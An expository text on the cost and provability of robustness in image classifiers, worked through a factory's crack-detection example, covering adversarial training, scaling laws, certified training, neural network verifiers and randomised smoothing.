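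Adversarial training helps when the requirement it adds rules out patterns that come only from noise, as in the flat-line example, but does harm when it weakens the one reliable feature and leaves irrelevant ones untouched. A designer may be able to tell which case applies by checking how the alteration affects the evidence for the correct answer. Extra unlabelled images can reduce the harm.

Otherwise the factory has to compare the two methods on held-back images, where small differences are hard to tell from chance. With 100 such images, the 4.4-point difference that Clarysse and colleagues found with early stopping would be smaller than the standard error of either error rate.

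### Choosing the strength from the same few data

Medical statisticians have met the same difficulty with shrinkage, a much simpler kind of protection. A clinical prediction model estimates a patient's risk from characteristics such as age and test results. When the sample is small, its predictions tend to be too extreme for new patients. Shrinkage, the usual remedy, pulls the model's coefficients towards zero. It is closely related to robust training. Schmidt and colleagues credit earlier researchers with showing that, for one common linear classifier, penalising large coefficients is equivalent to protecting against a particular set of alterations.

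Modellers usually estimate the amount of shrinkage from the same data they use to fit the model. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2021), in *Penalization and shrinkage methods produced unreliable clinical prediction models*, examined how uncertain that estimate is and how it affects predictions. They found the resulting models unreliable, especially when the sample was small.

For example, suppose a model has one coefficient, whose true value is 2, and its estimate, b, has a standard error of 1. Multiplying b by 2²/(2² + 1), or 0.8, gives the lowest average squared error. The modeller doesn't know the true value, but b² − 1 is an unbiased estimate of its square, so a natural substitute for 0.8 is (b² − 1)/b².

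| Estimate b | Estimated multiplier | Result after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 2.67 |

All three estimates are within one standard error of the truth, yet the multiplier ranges from 0 to 0.89. It shrinks the low estimate to zero and the high estimate the least, which is the opposite of what would help. With four times as much data, the standard error falls to 0.5, and estimates within one standard error of the truth give multipliers between 0.89 and 0.96. The method is then reliable, but with that much data shrinkage is nearly unnecessary.

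Simulations of full clinical models give similar results. Ben Van Calster and colleagues found in 2020 that shrinkage corrects over-extreme predictions well on average, but its effect varies widely between small datasets. This means that better performance in any single dataset "cannot be guaranteed", as *To tune or not to tune* (2021) puts it. In that paper's simulations, even the best penalty for each dataset, chosen using every patient's true risk, varied substantially between datasets. It varied less with larger samples, stronger effects, and a more even balance between patients with and without the outcome.

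Shrinkage can still be a good choice. *Review and evaluation of penalised regression methods for risk prediction* reports simulations based on 128 patients with penile cancer, 25 of whom had the outcome of interest. With only three to five outcomes for each predictor, every shrinkage method gave better-calibrated risks than fitting without shrinkage, although one popular method overcorrected. A modeller who uses shrinkage will therefore do better on average but may still do worse with the one dataset available.

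The form of the penalty matters as well as its strength. *Think before you shrink* (2023) responds to Riley and colleagues by testing alternatives to the standard method on subsets of 50 and 200 people from a study of 21,570. One alternative gives the treatment effect its own penalty, so that having many weak predictors doesn't make the method shrink a strong treatment effect too much. In a simulation where all the effects were equally weak, this extra flexibility reduced accuracy only slightly.

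Choosing such a penalty requires knowing in advance which effect is likely to be strong. The factory could make a similar choice by protecting against changes in lighting while still letting the classifier rely on the contrast along a crack. The knowledge needed for that choice would have to come from people who understand castings, because 300 images are too few to provide it.

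## How much computation does robustness cost?

Each step of adversarial training usually takes eight to eleven times as much computation as an ordinary training step, because the method has to search for a damaging alteration of every example before learning from it. With 300 images, even eleven times as much computation is a small amount. The computation becomes a serious burden when designers use very large models and synthetic datasets to make up for weak robustness or scarce data.

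### Counting the passes

Standard training repeats two operations. A forward pass runs an image through the network and measures the loss. A backward pass computes how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, so that the training program can adjust the weights to reduce the loss.

Adversarial training first has to find the allowed alteration that raises the loss most. For a linear classifier a formula gives the answer, but a deep network has no such formula. The usual method, projected gradient descent (PGD), therefore searches in steps:

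1. Start from a random alteration within the allowed limit.
2. Run a forward pass on the altered image, then a backward pass to see which way each pixel should move to raise the loss.
3. Move every pixel a small step that way, and trim any change that exceeds the limit.
4. Repeat the second and third steps, usually ten times in all, then train on the result.

Ten search steps and one weight update make eleven forward and eleven backward passes, which gives the common estimate of eleven times the ordinary cost. The true figure is somewhat lower. A backward pass costs about as much as two forward passes, and half of that goes on the weights, which the search leaves alone. In units of one forward pass:

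ordinary step = 1 + 2 = 3

adversarial step = 10 × (1 + 1) + 3 = 23

That is 7.7 times the computation of ordinary training. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) counted 27 units, or nine times the ordinary amount, for a popular variant that also runs the network on the unaltered image (*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*).

An attacker who wants one cracked housing accepted needs a single search, which takes about 20 units of computation. The factory must run a search on every image in each training pass through the dataset, so 300 images and 100 passes take 30,000 searches. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Meyers (2025) describes this kind of imbalance as a computational advantage for attackers. He also found that cheap, low-precision hardware can improve robustness without lowering accuracy, so a better defence doesn't always cost more.

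### Cheaper searches and how they fail

Free adversarial training, which Ali Shafahi and colleagues introduced in 2019, saves computation by using a single backward pass to update both the weights and the alteration. It trains on the same batch of images several times in a row so that the alteration can build up, and it goes through the dataset fewer times to compensate. The total computation is close to that of standard training, but each alteration targets a slightly outdated version of the network.

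Another way is to take only one search step, as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does. By the same count, this takes 5 units, or 1.7 times as many as an ordinary step. But single-step training can lead to catastrophic overfitting, a sudden and almost complete loss of robustness. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports these CIFAR-10 results for plain FGSM and for a version that adds random noise to each image before the step. In each pair, the first figure is accuracy on unaltered images and the second is accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks.

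| Allowed change per pixel, out of 255 | Plain FGSM | FGSM with added noise |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90.8%, 74.7% | 89.3%, 73.1% |
| 4 | 87.9%, 61.6% | 86.3%, 59.8% |
| 8 | 84.9%, 0.0% | 74.7%, 41.7% |
| 12 | 80.2%, 0.0% | 62.6%, 30.2% |

The collapse happens because the network learns to handle only the alteration that one step produces. Its loss then curves sharply between the original image and that alteration, and an attack that takes several steps can find the errors in between. The collapse isn't visible in the training loss or in accuracy on unaltered images. At a limit of 8, the collapsed network is ten points more accurate on unaltered images than the one that didn't collapse, so a factory that compared only this accuracy would choose the network with no robustness. Testing each version against a multi-step attack on a few held-back images would reveal the problem with little extra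 computation.

Added noise lets the network withstand larger changes before it collapses, but it can still collapse. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares the noisy version with ten-step training on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. At a limit of 8, the noisy version reached 22.7% under AutoAttack and ten-step training reached 23.8%. At a limit of 32, the noisy version fell to zero, while ten-step training kept 4.1%.

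Newer methods try to prevent the collapse. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) adds a guard to a fast method that collapses in half its runs. None of the four guarded runs collapsed, and they averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, 0.46 points above the best published fast method. In the paper's comparison, only a multi-step method that needs several times as much computation did better. Four runs are too few to show that the guard is reliable, since a method that still collapsed a quarter of the time would have a 32% chance of completing all four without a collapse.

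### What more computation buys

Cheaper searches save computation for a given model and dataset. Bartoldson and colleagues asked the opposite question, how much robustness a designer can gain by spending more. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images of varying quality, using more than 10²² arithmetic operations in total. They then fitted a formula for the loss, which combines performance on unaltered and attacked images:

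loss = A/N^0.24 + B/D^0.23 + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and E is the loss that would remain however large both became. If the synthetic images were indistinguishable in quality from real ones, A would be 6.69, B 9.89 and E 0.48. Because the exponents are small, halving the first term takes 18 times as many parameters, and halving the second takes 20 times as many images. Since computation grows with N × D, halving both terms takes about 370 times as much computation.

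Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a line that converts loss into accuracy under attack. Together, the two formulas give these predictions for the best mix of model and dataset size:

| Training operations | Best image generator in the study | Perfect image generator |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 73% | 78% |
| 10²² | 76% | 81% |
| 10²⁵ | 80% | 86% |
| 10³⁰ | 83% | 89% |
| Unlimited | 84% | 90% |

The formula was useful at the scales the researchers could train. According to the formula, the previous record holder was too large for its training data, and a model less than a third of its size beat it by about one point with the same training computation. Their best model reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.68% on unaltered images. By the same formula, a designer can halve a model's size with only about 10% more training computation, which would suit a factory that needs a small, fast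 classifier.

The longer extrapolation is much less certain. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human accuracy would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 leading graphics processors. That is hundreds of millions of times the computation of their largest run, and the estimate assumes that training methods don't improve. Their human benchmark is also rough. Three members of the team classified the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the best model, and the researchers assumed that people would get the other 7,371 right. This gave an average accuracy of 90.46%, close to the formula's ceiling.

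Part of the remaining error comes from the test. Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the 2,629 images invalid because the attack had made the labelled object unrecognisable or turned it into something else. A network should not learn to give such images their original labels, however much computation goes into training it. Without the invalid images, the model's score rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

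The best CIFAR-10 result in recent sources is only slightly higher. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists a top score of 75.28% under AutoAttack among 98 models published between 2018 and 2024. That model's accuracy on unaltered images is 93.6%, which is 5.9 points below that of the best standard classifier. It comes from *MeanSparse* (2024), which started with the trained network from Bartoldson and colleagues and suppressed small variations in its internal features. By the scaling formula, gaining those 1.6 points through computation alone would have taken about four times as much training. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks the original network first on the same leaderboard, but either way the record dates from 2024.

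For language models, the computation needed for robustness may grow more slowly than model size. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measured the computation needed to reduce the success rate of one automated attack to 10% or less. Its fitted exponents, between 0.55 and 0.66, mean that a model ten times larger needs roughly four times as much defensive training. The choice of attack used in training mattered more than model size, since no model reached the target when trained against a weaker attack that used random tokens.

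These studies are less helpful for scarce data than they appear. The best model of 2024 trained on 500 million samples, nearly all of them synthetic, but the generators that produced them had learned from CIFAR-10's 50,000 real training images. In effect, computation turned a moderate dataset into a huge one. A factory with 300 images could pay for the same computation and still lack a generator that can produce realistic images of defective housings.

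### Why a smooth fit needs a large model

A model with about n parameters can usually fit n training examples. Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved in 2021 that a model needs at least about n × d parameters to fit noisy examples robustly, so that small changes in the input cause only small changes in the output. Here d is the number of dimensions in which the inputs vary.

Let L be the model's steepness, the fastest rate at which its output can change as the input moves. If the inputs are well spread in many dimensions, as normally distributed inputs are, a smooth function takes almost the same value nearly everywhere, and its values vary by only about L/√d. A function that barely varies can match the random errors in n labels only by a coincidence with probability of roughly exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters offers about exp(p) meaningfully different functions to choose from. For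 one of them to match the noise, p has to be at least nd/L², ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Rearranging gives

L ≥ √(nd/p)

For 300 images of 160,000 pixels, nd is 48 million. If we ignore the constants, a network with 3 million parameters that fitted the label noise would be at least four times as steep as one with 48 million. If the images varied in only 100 independent ways, 30,000 parameters would be enough, and almost any network has that many. The number of parameters needed grows with the number of examples, so it is smallest when data are scarce.

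The size given by the theorem is necessary but not sufficient for robustness, so a large model can still be fragile. The theorem also applies only if the labels are noisy and the model fits them more closely than the true pattern does. A designer can avoid the size requirement by correcting the labels or by stopping training before the model memorises their errors. The proof also doesn't cover models with extremely large weights.

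Evidence from existing models is consistent with the idea that size helps, though it doesn't test the theorem. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that each tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a drop of about 13 percentage points in the average success rate of attacks. Most of the attacks were random changes, masks and image corruptions rather than searches for the worst case. Larger models also tend to have better training data, so size may not explain the whole drop.

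### Asking for less than the worst case

If searching for the worst alteration takes too much computation, a designer can settle for protecting against most alterations. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) counts a prediction as a failure only if more than a share ρ of the allowed alterations would make it wrong. If ρ is 1%, the classifier must be right on at least 99% of them.

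Training on this rule directly is difficult, so their algorithm minimises the average loss over the worst share ρ of alterations, which is never lower than the loss at the cut-off. It draws M random alterations of each image and estimates the cut-off, neither of which needs a backward pass, then updates the weights using the losses above the cut-off.

Robey and colleagues say that this takes considerably less computation than adversarial training, but the saving depends on M. With five random alterations and one estimate of the cut-off, a training step takes at most 15 units on the earlier count, compared with 23 for ten-step adversarial training. With ten alterations, it takes at most 30. Ten random draws also have only a 10% chance of including any of the worst 1%, so meeting a strict requirement takes many more draws.

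Their CIFAR-10 results show what is lost by relaxing the requirement. The last column is the share of images that the model still classifies correctly under at least 99% of random alterations.

| Training | Unaltered images | Under PGD attack | Right on 99% of alterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.4% | 1.3% | 79.2% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 84.4% | 47.1% | 82.3% |
| Probabilistically robust | 93.8% | 0.7% | 88.6% |

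The method keeps nearly all the clean accuracy and handles random changes best, but it offers no protection against an attacker. The trade-off is so favourable because, with many dimensions, a random alteration is almost perpendicular to the most damaging direction. In a simple model analysed by Robey and colleagues, tolerating 99% of random alterations in d dimensions only requires tolerating a push in the most damaging direction that is 2.33/√d times as large, or about 0.6% as large for 160,000 pixels.

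Dust and glare change neighbouring pixels together, so they aren't random in this sense. The designer would have to sample realistic dust and glare, which again requires knowing what they look like.

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a later comparison of 229 models trained by 13 methods on seven datasets, also casts doubt on the advantage. In most cases, adversarial training gave better protection than the specialised methods against both random changes and attacks, with little or no extra computation. The specialised methods kept higher accuracy on unaltered images and had a smaller gap between training and test performance. A hybrid could combine the strengths of both, but it took longer to train. Accuracy on unaltered images is therefore a stronger argument for probabilistic robustness than savings in computation.

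### Robustness to corrupted data

Robustness to corrupted training data can take much less computation. To estimate the typical depth of a bolt hole when a few readings are wildly wrong, the factory can take the median, which requires little more than sorting the readings. One reading that is 1,000 micrometres too high raises the mean of 100 readings by 10 micrometres but hardly changes the median.

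Robust estimation becomes harder when each record contains many measurements. Taking the median of each measurement separately still takes little computation, but the errors add up. If 10% of records are corrupt and the rest are normally distributed, each median can shift by about 0.14 standard deviations. Over 10,000 measurements, the combined estimate can be off by 0.14 × √10,000, or 14 standard deviations. The Tukey median, a point that is central in every direction at once, avoids this build-up, but known exact methods for computing it take time that grows exponentially with the number of measurements per record.

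Efficient alternatives date from 2016, when Ilias Diakonikolas and colleagues, and separately Kevin Lai, Anup Rao and Santosh Vempala, published polynomial-time methods whose error depends little or not at all on the dimension. One of these methods filters out corrupt records. Such records can move the mean far only by increasing the variance in some direction, so the program finds the direction with the largest variance. If that variance is higher than clean data would allow, the program removes the most extreme records in that direction and repeats.

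The filter requires a rough estimate of how much clean data should vary, and enough records to measure that variation. At a 10% corruption rate, the theory requires about 100 times as many records as dimensions, or a million records in this example. A factory with 300 images would have to reduce each one to a few measurements before using the filter. The filter also removes only errors that stand out, so it could miss the inspectors' consistent mistakes about hairline cracks.

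### Paying at the time of use

A system can also use extra computation each time it makes a decision. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) tested this on models that process both images and text, by giving them longer prompts or more room to reason. The extra computation could make a model much more resistant to attack if training had already made it robust enough to follow its security instructions on attacked inputs. Better performance on ordinary inputs didn't guarantee better performance under attack. Most of the models tested were small. The paper also cites work by Wu and colleagues in which longer reasoning increased the risk when attackers could see the reasoning or the model acted on its own.

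This extra computation is also repeated for every housing. Adversarial training on 300 images for 100 rounds is a one-time computation equivalent to 690,000 forward passes. If the factory makes a million housings a year and runs ten passes on each instead of one, it adds nine million passes every year. Randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input to obtain a provable guarantee, also multiplies the computation for each housing.

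## What can be proved about a robust system, and what must be given up to prove it?

A designer can sometimes prove that no change to an image within a stated limit will alter how a classifier labels it. Such proofs usually cover only small changes, and the networks for which they are possible tend to be less accurate. Weaker forms of assurance restrict the network less but can miss failures.

### Four kinds of assurance

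Suppose the factory's classifier correctly rejects a photograph of a cracked housing. The factory wants to know whether different lighting could make the classifier accept the housing, and it can investigate this in four ways.

| Method | What a good result establishes | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Attack testing: search for a damaging alteration | This search found nothing | A better search might find one |
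| Statistical testing: try random cases and count failures | The failure rate is probably below some limit | Rare failures, and conditions outside the test |
| Sound but incomplete verification: calculate limits on the network's output | No allowed alteration changes the verdict | Many safe cases that the method can't prove |
| Sound and complete verification: divide the problem until every part has an answer | No allowed alteration changes the verdict | Cases that exceed the time limit |

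Attack testing can prove that the classifier has a weakness by finding one alteration that makes it accept the crack, but finding none doesn't prove robustness, because the search may have been poor. In *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification*, Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi (2022) advise designers to consider attackers who know the network's weights, although most real attackers see only its output.

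A network can also resist every known attack and still be impossible to verify in practice. *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark of training methods, let an attacker change each pixel of an MNIST digit by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. An adversarially trained network still classified 98.97% of digits correctly. But given 1,000 seconds per digit, a verifier couldn't prove robustness on any of the first ten, though the network may be as robust as the attacks suggest. Ten digits are a small sample. A verifier that could prove robustness on a quarter of all digits would still fail on ten in a row about 6% of the time.

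### What 300 successful tests show

If a classifier fails on a share q of housings, the chance that it passes all n independent tests is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of q that makes this chance 5%. For large n, this limit is about 3/n.

| Tests passed without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
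| 3 million | 0.0001% |

300 tests without a failure support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 1%. At a factory that makes a million housings a year, that still allows 10,000 errors. A single failure among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

The factory can say even less about defects. If it kept all 40 of its defective images for testing and the classifier caught every one, the classifier could still miss 7% of defective housings. If five of those images showed hairline cracks, the classifier could still miss 45% of such cracks. The factory would also have no defective images left for training.

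These limits hold only if the test images are a random sample of the conditions that matter and played no part in choosing the classifier. For example, tests with a clean lens don't show how the classifier performs with a dusty one. Such sampling also can't rule out a rare alteration that an attacker might look for.

### How a sound bound becomes loose

A verifier calculates limits on what the network could output under all the alterations at once, instead of trying each one. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, carries a lowest and a highest value through each layer.

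Consider a network with two neurons. Its input x is the brightness of the image, where 0 is normal and the allowed range is −1 to 1. The neurons compute

a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, −x)

and the output is 1.5 − a − b. A positive output means that the classifier rejects the cracked housing. Since a + b is just the size of x, the output never falls below 0.5, so the classifier is safe.

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, describe each range by its centre and half-width. A weighted sum of inputs has the weighted sum of their centres as its centre, plus any constant. Its half-width is the sum of their half-widths, each multiplied by the size of its weight. For this network the calculation goes as follows:

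1. Both x and −x range from −1 to 1.
2. After negative values become zero, a and b each range from 0 to 1, with centre 0.5 and half-width 0.5.
3. The output has centre 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5 and half-width 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so its range is −0.5 to 1.5.

The bound is sound because the calculated range contains every output the network can produce. But it is loose because the method treats the two neurons as if they varied independently. An output of −0.5 would require a and b both to equal 1, and the image can't be at its brightest and darkest at the same time. In a deep network, the overestimate can build up from layer to layer.

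The lower limit is negative, which can happen whether the classifier is safe or unsafe, so the verifier can't prove either. If the allowed brightness ran from −2 to 2, the calculated lower limit would be −2.5, and the classifier really would accept the crack at either extreme.

Linear bound propagation gives better bounds by tracking how each neuron depends on the input. For x between −1 and 1, a is at most (1 + x)/2 and b is at most (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds these limits, the x terms cancel, so a + b is at most 1 and the output is at least 0.5. This bound is exact, but the method also becomes loose in larger networks.

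### Why a complete answer can take exponential time

A verifier can also tighten the bound by splitting the range of x in half. If x is between 0 and 1, b is always zero, so interval propagation gives an output between 0.5 and 1.5. The result is the same for x between −1 and 0. Since the two halves cover the whole range, these bounds prove that the classifier is safe.

Each neuron of this type behaves linearly while its input stays on one side of zero. Once the verifier fixes the side for every neuron, it can calculate the output limits exactly. But if k neurons could fall on either side, it may have to check 2ᵏ combinations. Twenty such neurons give about a million, and 300 give about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

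Practical verifiers use branch and bound to avoid most of this work. They calculate a bound for each part of the problem, set aside any part the bound proves safe, and split only the rest. They stop early if they find a counterexample, an input that breaks the requirement. Kaulen and colleagues note that the exact problem is NP-hard, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

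Conventional software is even harder to verify. Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, explain that no tool can correctly decide for every program whether it meets its specification. A sound tool must therefore require human help, accept only some programs, or sometimes fail to give a useful answer. A neural network of fixed size, by contrast, is simple enough that a complete method exists in principle, so the practical limit is time.

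### What verifiers could handle in 2026

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual competition that measures the progress of verifiers. It gives results for 13 tools on 3,373 cases in the main track. Each case combines a network, a requirement and a time limit, and a tool solves it by finding a proof or a counterexample. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 cases, or 94%. It combines linear bounds with branch and bound and runs on graphics processors. Its results on six of the 24 sets of cases show how much the difficulty varies.

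| Task | Parameters | Cases | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-related sentence classification | 4,000 | 1,080 | 100% |
| Aircraft collision warnings | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| Small photographs, vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 62% |
| Traffic signs, networks with mostly two-valued weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 80% |
| Small photographs in 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 80% |
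| Large photographs (VGG16) | 138 million | 18 | 100% |

A network's number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The largest network takes images of about the same size as the factory's, and the winner proved all 18 requirements for it, which covered changes ranging from a single pixel to the whole image. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller but contain operations that are harder to bound. In every traffic-sign case that a tool solved, it found a counterexample rather than a proof of safety.

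These rates don't predict how well a verifier would do on a new network. Almost a third of all cases come from the sentence task, and all of those are small, which tends to raise the rates. The transformer and 100-class tasks exclude cases that a simple method could already prove, which tends to lower them.

SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entrant, shows how far a verifier can get without branching. It runs a standard attack, then tries linear bounds, and stops if neither settles the case. It solved 46% of the cases and produced 544 proofs, compared with the winner's 1,982. Some of that difference comes from hardware, because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor.

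SuperSimple's results also show that a standard attack can miss many counterexamples. One set of 60 cases included counterexamples that its designers had hidden from such attacks. SuperSimple found none of them, and α,β-CROWN found 45.

### Training a network that is easier to verify

Certified training makes verification part of the training goal. Adversarial training underestimates the worst-case loss whenever its search misses the most damaging alteration. Certified training calculates the loss from the verifier's bounds instead, so it can't underestimate:

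loss under the attack found ≤ true worst-case loss ≤ loss calculated from the bounds

Reducing the right-hand figure in training lowers the true worst-case loss, but it also penalises the network for failures that can't happen.

The two-neuron network shows how this reduces accuracy. Suppose the output is 1.5 − wa − wb, where training sets the weight w. The true output stays positive as long as w is below 1.5, but the interval bound stays positive only if w is below 0.75. Certified training would therefore push w below 0.75. If other images require a strong response to brightness, the network loses accuracy on them without gaining any real protection on this one.

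Perhaps surprisingly, the most successful certified training methods rely on interval propagation, despite its loose bounds. Recent versions soften the requirement. MTL-IBP, for example, minimises a weighted average of the loss from the bounds and the loss under an attack. Ladner and colleagues give these results for networks trained this way:

| Images and allowed change per pixel | Right on unaltered images | Provably right under every allowed change | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
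|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, wider network | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes), 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

The wider network in the second row has lower certified accuracy than the narrower one, but this may be only because the verifier left more of its cases undecided. If every undecided case were robust, the wider network would reach 74.6% and the narrower one 72.6%. A designer who chose by certified accuracy might therefore reject the more robust network because it is harder to verify.

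At a limit of 8/255, certified training produces a network that misclassifies 43% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images. The best adversarially trained model described earlier misclassifies only 6.4%, though its greater size and far larger training set probably explain part of the difference. However, its 75% accuracy under attack was measured only against known attacks.

A network trained to be provably robust can lose little accuracy when the task is easy. In the MNIST test from *CTBENCH*, a network trained with interval bounds classified 98.87% of unaltered digits correctly, 0.6 points below the adversarially trained network. A verifier could prove that it classifies 98.26% of digits correctly under every change of up to 0.1 per pixel. The task is easy because images of different digits differ by far more than that.

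Kaulen and colleagues made the fairest recent comparison of certified training methods. Earlier studies usually reported one setting per method, so the results depended on how each team balanced accuracy against provable robustness. Kaulen and colleagues gave four methods the same tuning budget and compared them over the whole range of trade-offs. No method was best throughout. At 8/255, plain interval training from 2018 still matched newer methods over part of the range, and the differences were modest everywhere.

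Kaulen and colleagues also found that published results are too optimistic, because researchers commonly tune their methods on the test set. When the team tuned on separate images instead, every trade-off curve was worse. This bias is another example of the optimiser's curse. All these networks learned from at least 50,000 images, so the results don't show how certified training would perform with 300.

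Verification adds computing time. Checking the MTL-IBP networks for one CIFAR-10 comparison took 1,311 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Cutting the limit to 100 seconds reduced this to 208 hours and led to the same conclusions, so the last few proofs took most of the time.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can provide a guarantee for a network that is too large or complex to verify directly, because it uses only the network's verdicts. The factory makes many copies of an image, adds independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of each copy, and takes the majority verdict. Let p be a lower confidence limit on the winning verdict's share of all possible noisy copies. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that, if p is above one half, the majority verdict stays the same for any alteration smaller than

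radius = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes.

The formula comes from treating the noisy copies as a cloud centred on the image. Altering the image moves the whole cloud. In the worst case, the region where the network gives the winning verdict ends at a flat boundary and the cloud moves straight towards it. If a share p of the cloud starts on the winning side, the centre starts σΦ⁻¹(p) from the boundary, and the winning verdict keeps its majority until the centre reaches it.

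The factory can't observe the true share, so it has to estimate that share from a finite number of copies. If all n copies agree and the factory accepts a 0.1% chance of error, p is 0.001 to the power 1/n. With σ = 0.5, the radius grows slowly with the number of copies.

| Noisy copies, all in agreement | Lower limit p | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
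| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |

A thousand times as much computation makes the radius only about 2.5 times as large. If the network classifies 1% of noisy copies differently, the radius can't exceed about 1.16, however many copies the factory uses.

Even the largest radius in the table, 1.91, covers very little dust. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, turning four black pixels white is an alteration of size √4, or 2, which is outside the radius. An alteration of size 1.91 spread evenly over a 400 × 400 image changes each pixel by about one brightness level out of 255.

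Smoothing also reduces accuracy, because the network has to classify very noisy images. With σ = 0.5, the typical noise in each pixel is half the difference between black and white, which could hide a hairline crack. Less noise would preserve the crack but shrink the radius in proportion. The guarantee applies only to the majority verdict, so inspecting a million housings a year, with 1,000 noisy copies of each image, would take a billion passes through the network. Up to 0.1% of the certificates could also be wrong.

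### From the proof to the production line

A proof about a network may not hold when the network runs on a computer, because computers round numbers. In single-precision arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, because the sum rounds back to 100 million, while subtracting before adding the 1 gives 1. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but the deployed network adds rounded numbers in an order that may depend on the hardware. Urban and Miné accept that some tools are sound only for idealised arithmetic, but they expect this limit to be stated clearly.

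Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed in 2020 that this gap can invalidate a proof. They found images that fooled a network even though a complete verifier had certified it as robust on them. In 2025, Attila Szász and colleagues built networks whose behavior depends on the precision and order of the calculations, and these networks misled every verifier the team tested. Even a verifier that allows for its own rounding errors may not account for those of the deployed system.

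These cases were constructed deliberately, and ordinary rounding errors should rarely reverse a verdict with a wide margin. A factory that trains its own network could require the proven margin to exceed any plausible rounding error. It would have more reason to worry about a network from a supplier it doesn't trust.

Rounding also makes it harder to judge the verifiers. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that slightly exceeded the input limits, so one tool could prove a case safe while another offered a counterexample, and both could be right under the rules. In 2026, the organisers required inputs to meet the limits exactly. A counterexample whose output missed the required value by no more than 0.0001 still received points, but the organisers didn't use it to mark another tool's proof as wrong.

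Verifiers have bugs of their own. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition had at least one result marked incorrect. The winner had one, the fourth-placed tool had 94, and another had 955, which its developer blamed on a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. These counts include missing or invalid counterexamples, so they don't measure how often a tool reported an unsafe network as safe.

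The count would miss some mistakes. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 of the vision transformer cases, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. The designers of that task had removed most cases with known counterexamples, and Ladner and colleagues warn that the task may not expose unsound tools. ACT had ten results marked incorrect on other tasks. Its vision transformer results may be right, but the competition can't confirm them. In the long term, the organisers aim to require proofs that an independent program can check.

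A correct proof may also cover different alterations from those the system will meet in use. Most image benchmarks let every pixel change by a small amount, while a speck of dust changes a few pixels completely. One task in the competition uses a more realistic disturbance, the movement of a camera in a room, and the winner solved 99% of the cases in that task. But the movements are only around a hundredth of a millimetre, or a few ten-thousandths of a degree, and a camera on a vibrating production line could easily move further.

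Finally, a proof for an image covers only alterations of that image. It shows that the verdict stays the same, which doesn't help if the inspectors' label was wrong. It also doesn't cover other housings. Even if a verifier certified all 40 defective images, the statistical limit from earlier would still apply, and up to 7% of future defective housings might lack the same protection.

### The value of a narrow proof

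Narrow proofs are still useful because they exclude a whole class of failures, which testing can't do. Urban and Miné cite Astrée, a tool that aircraft manufacturers use to check control software. It proves that a program is free of certain run-time errors, such as invalid memory access, and can handle a few million lines of code with very few false alarms. It doesn't prove that the program flies the aircraft well, so engineers check that by other methods, but they no longer have to search for the errors that Astrée has excluded.

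A proof about source code might not hold for the program that runs on an aircraft, because the compiler that translates the code could introduce errors. Aircraft manufacturers therefore use a compiler that has itself been proved correct. Neural networks would need similar links between the network a verifier checks, the arithmetic of the processor and the camera that supplies the images.

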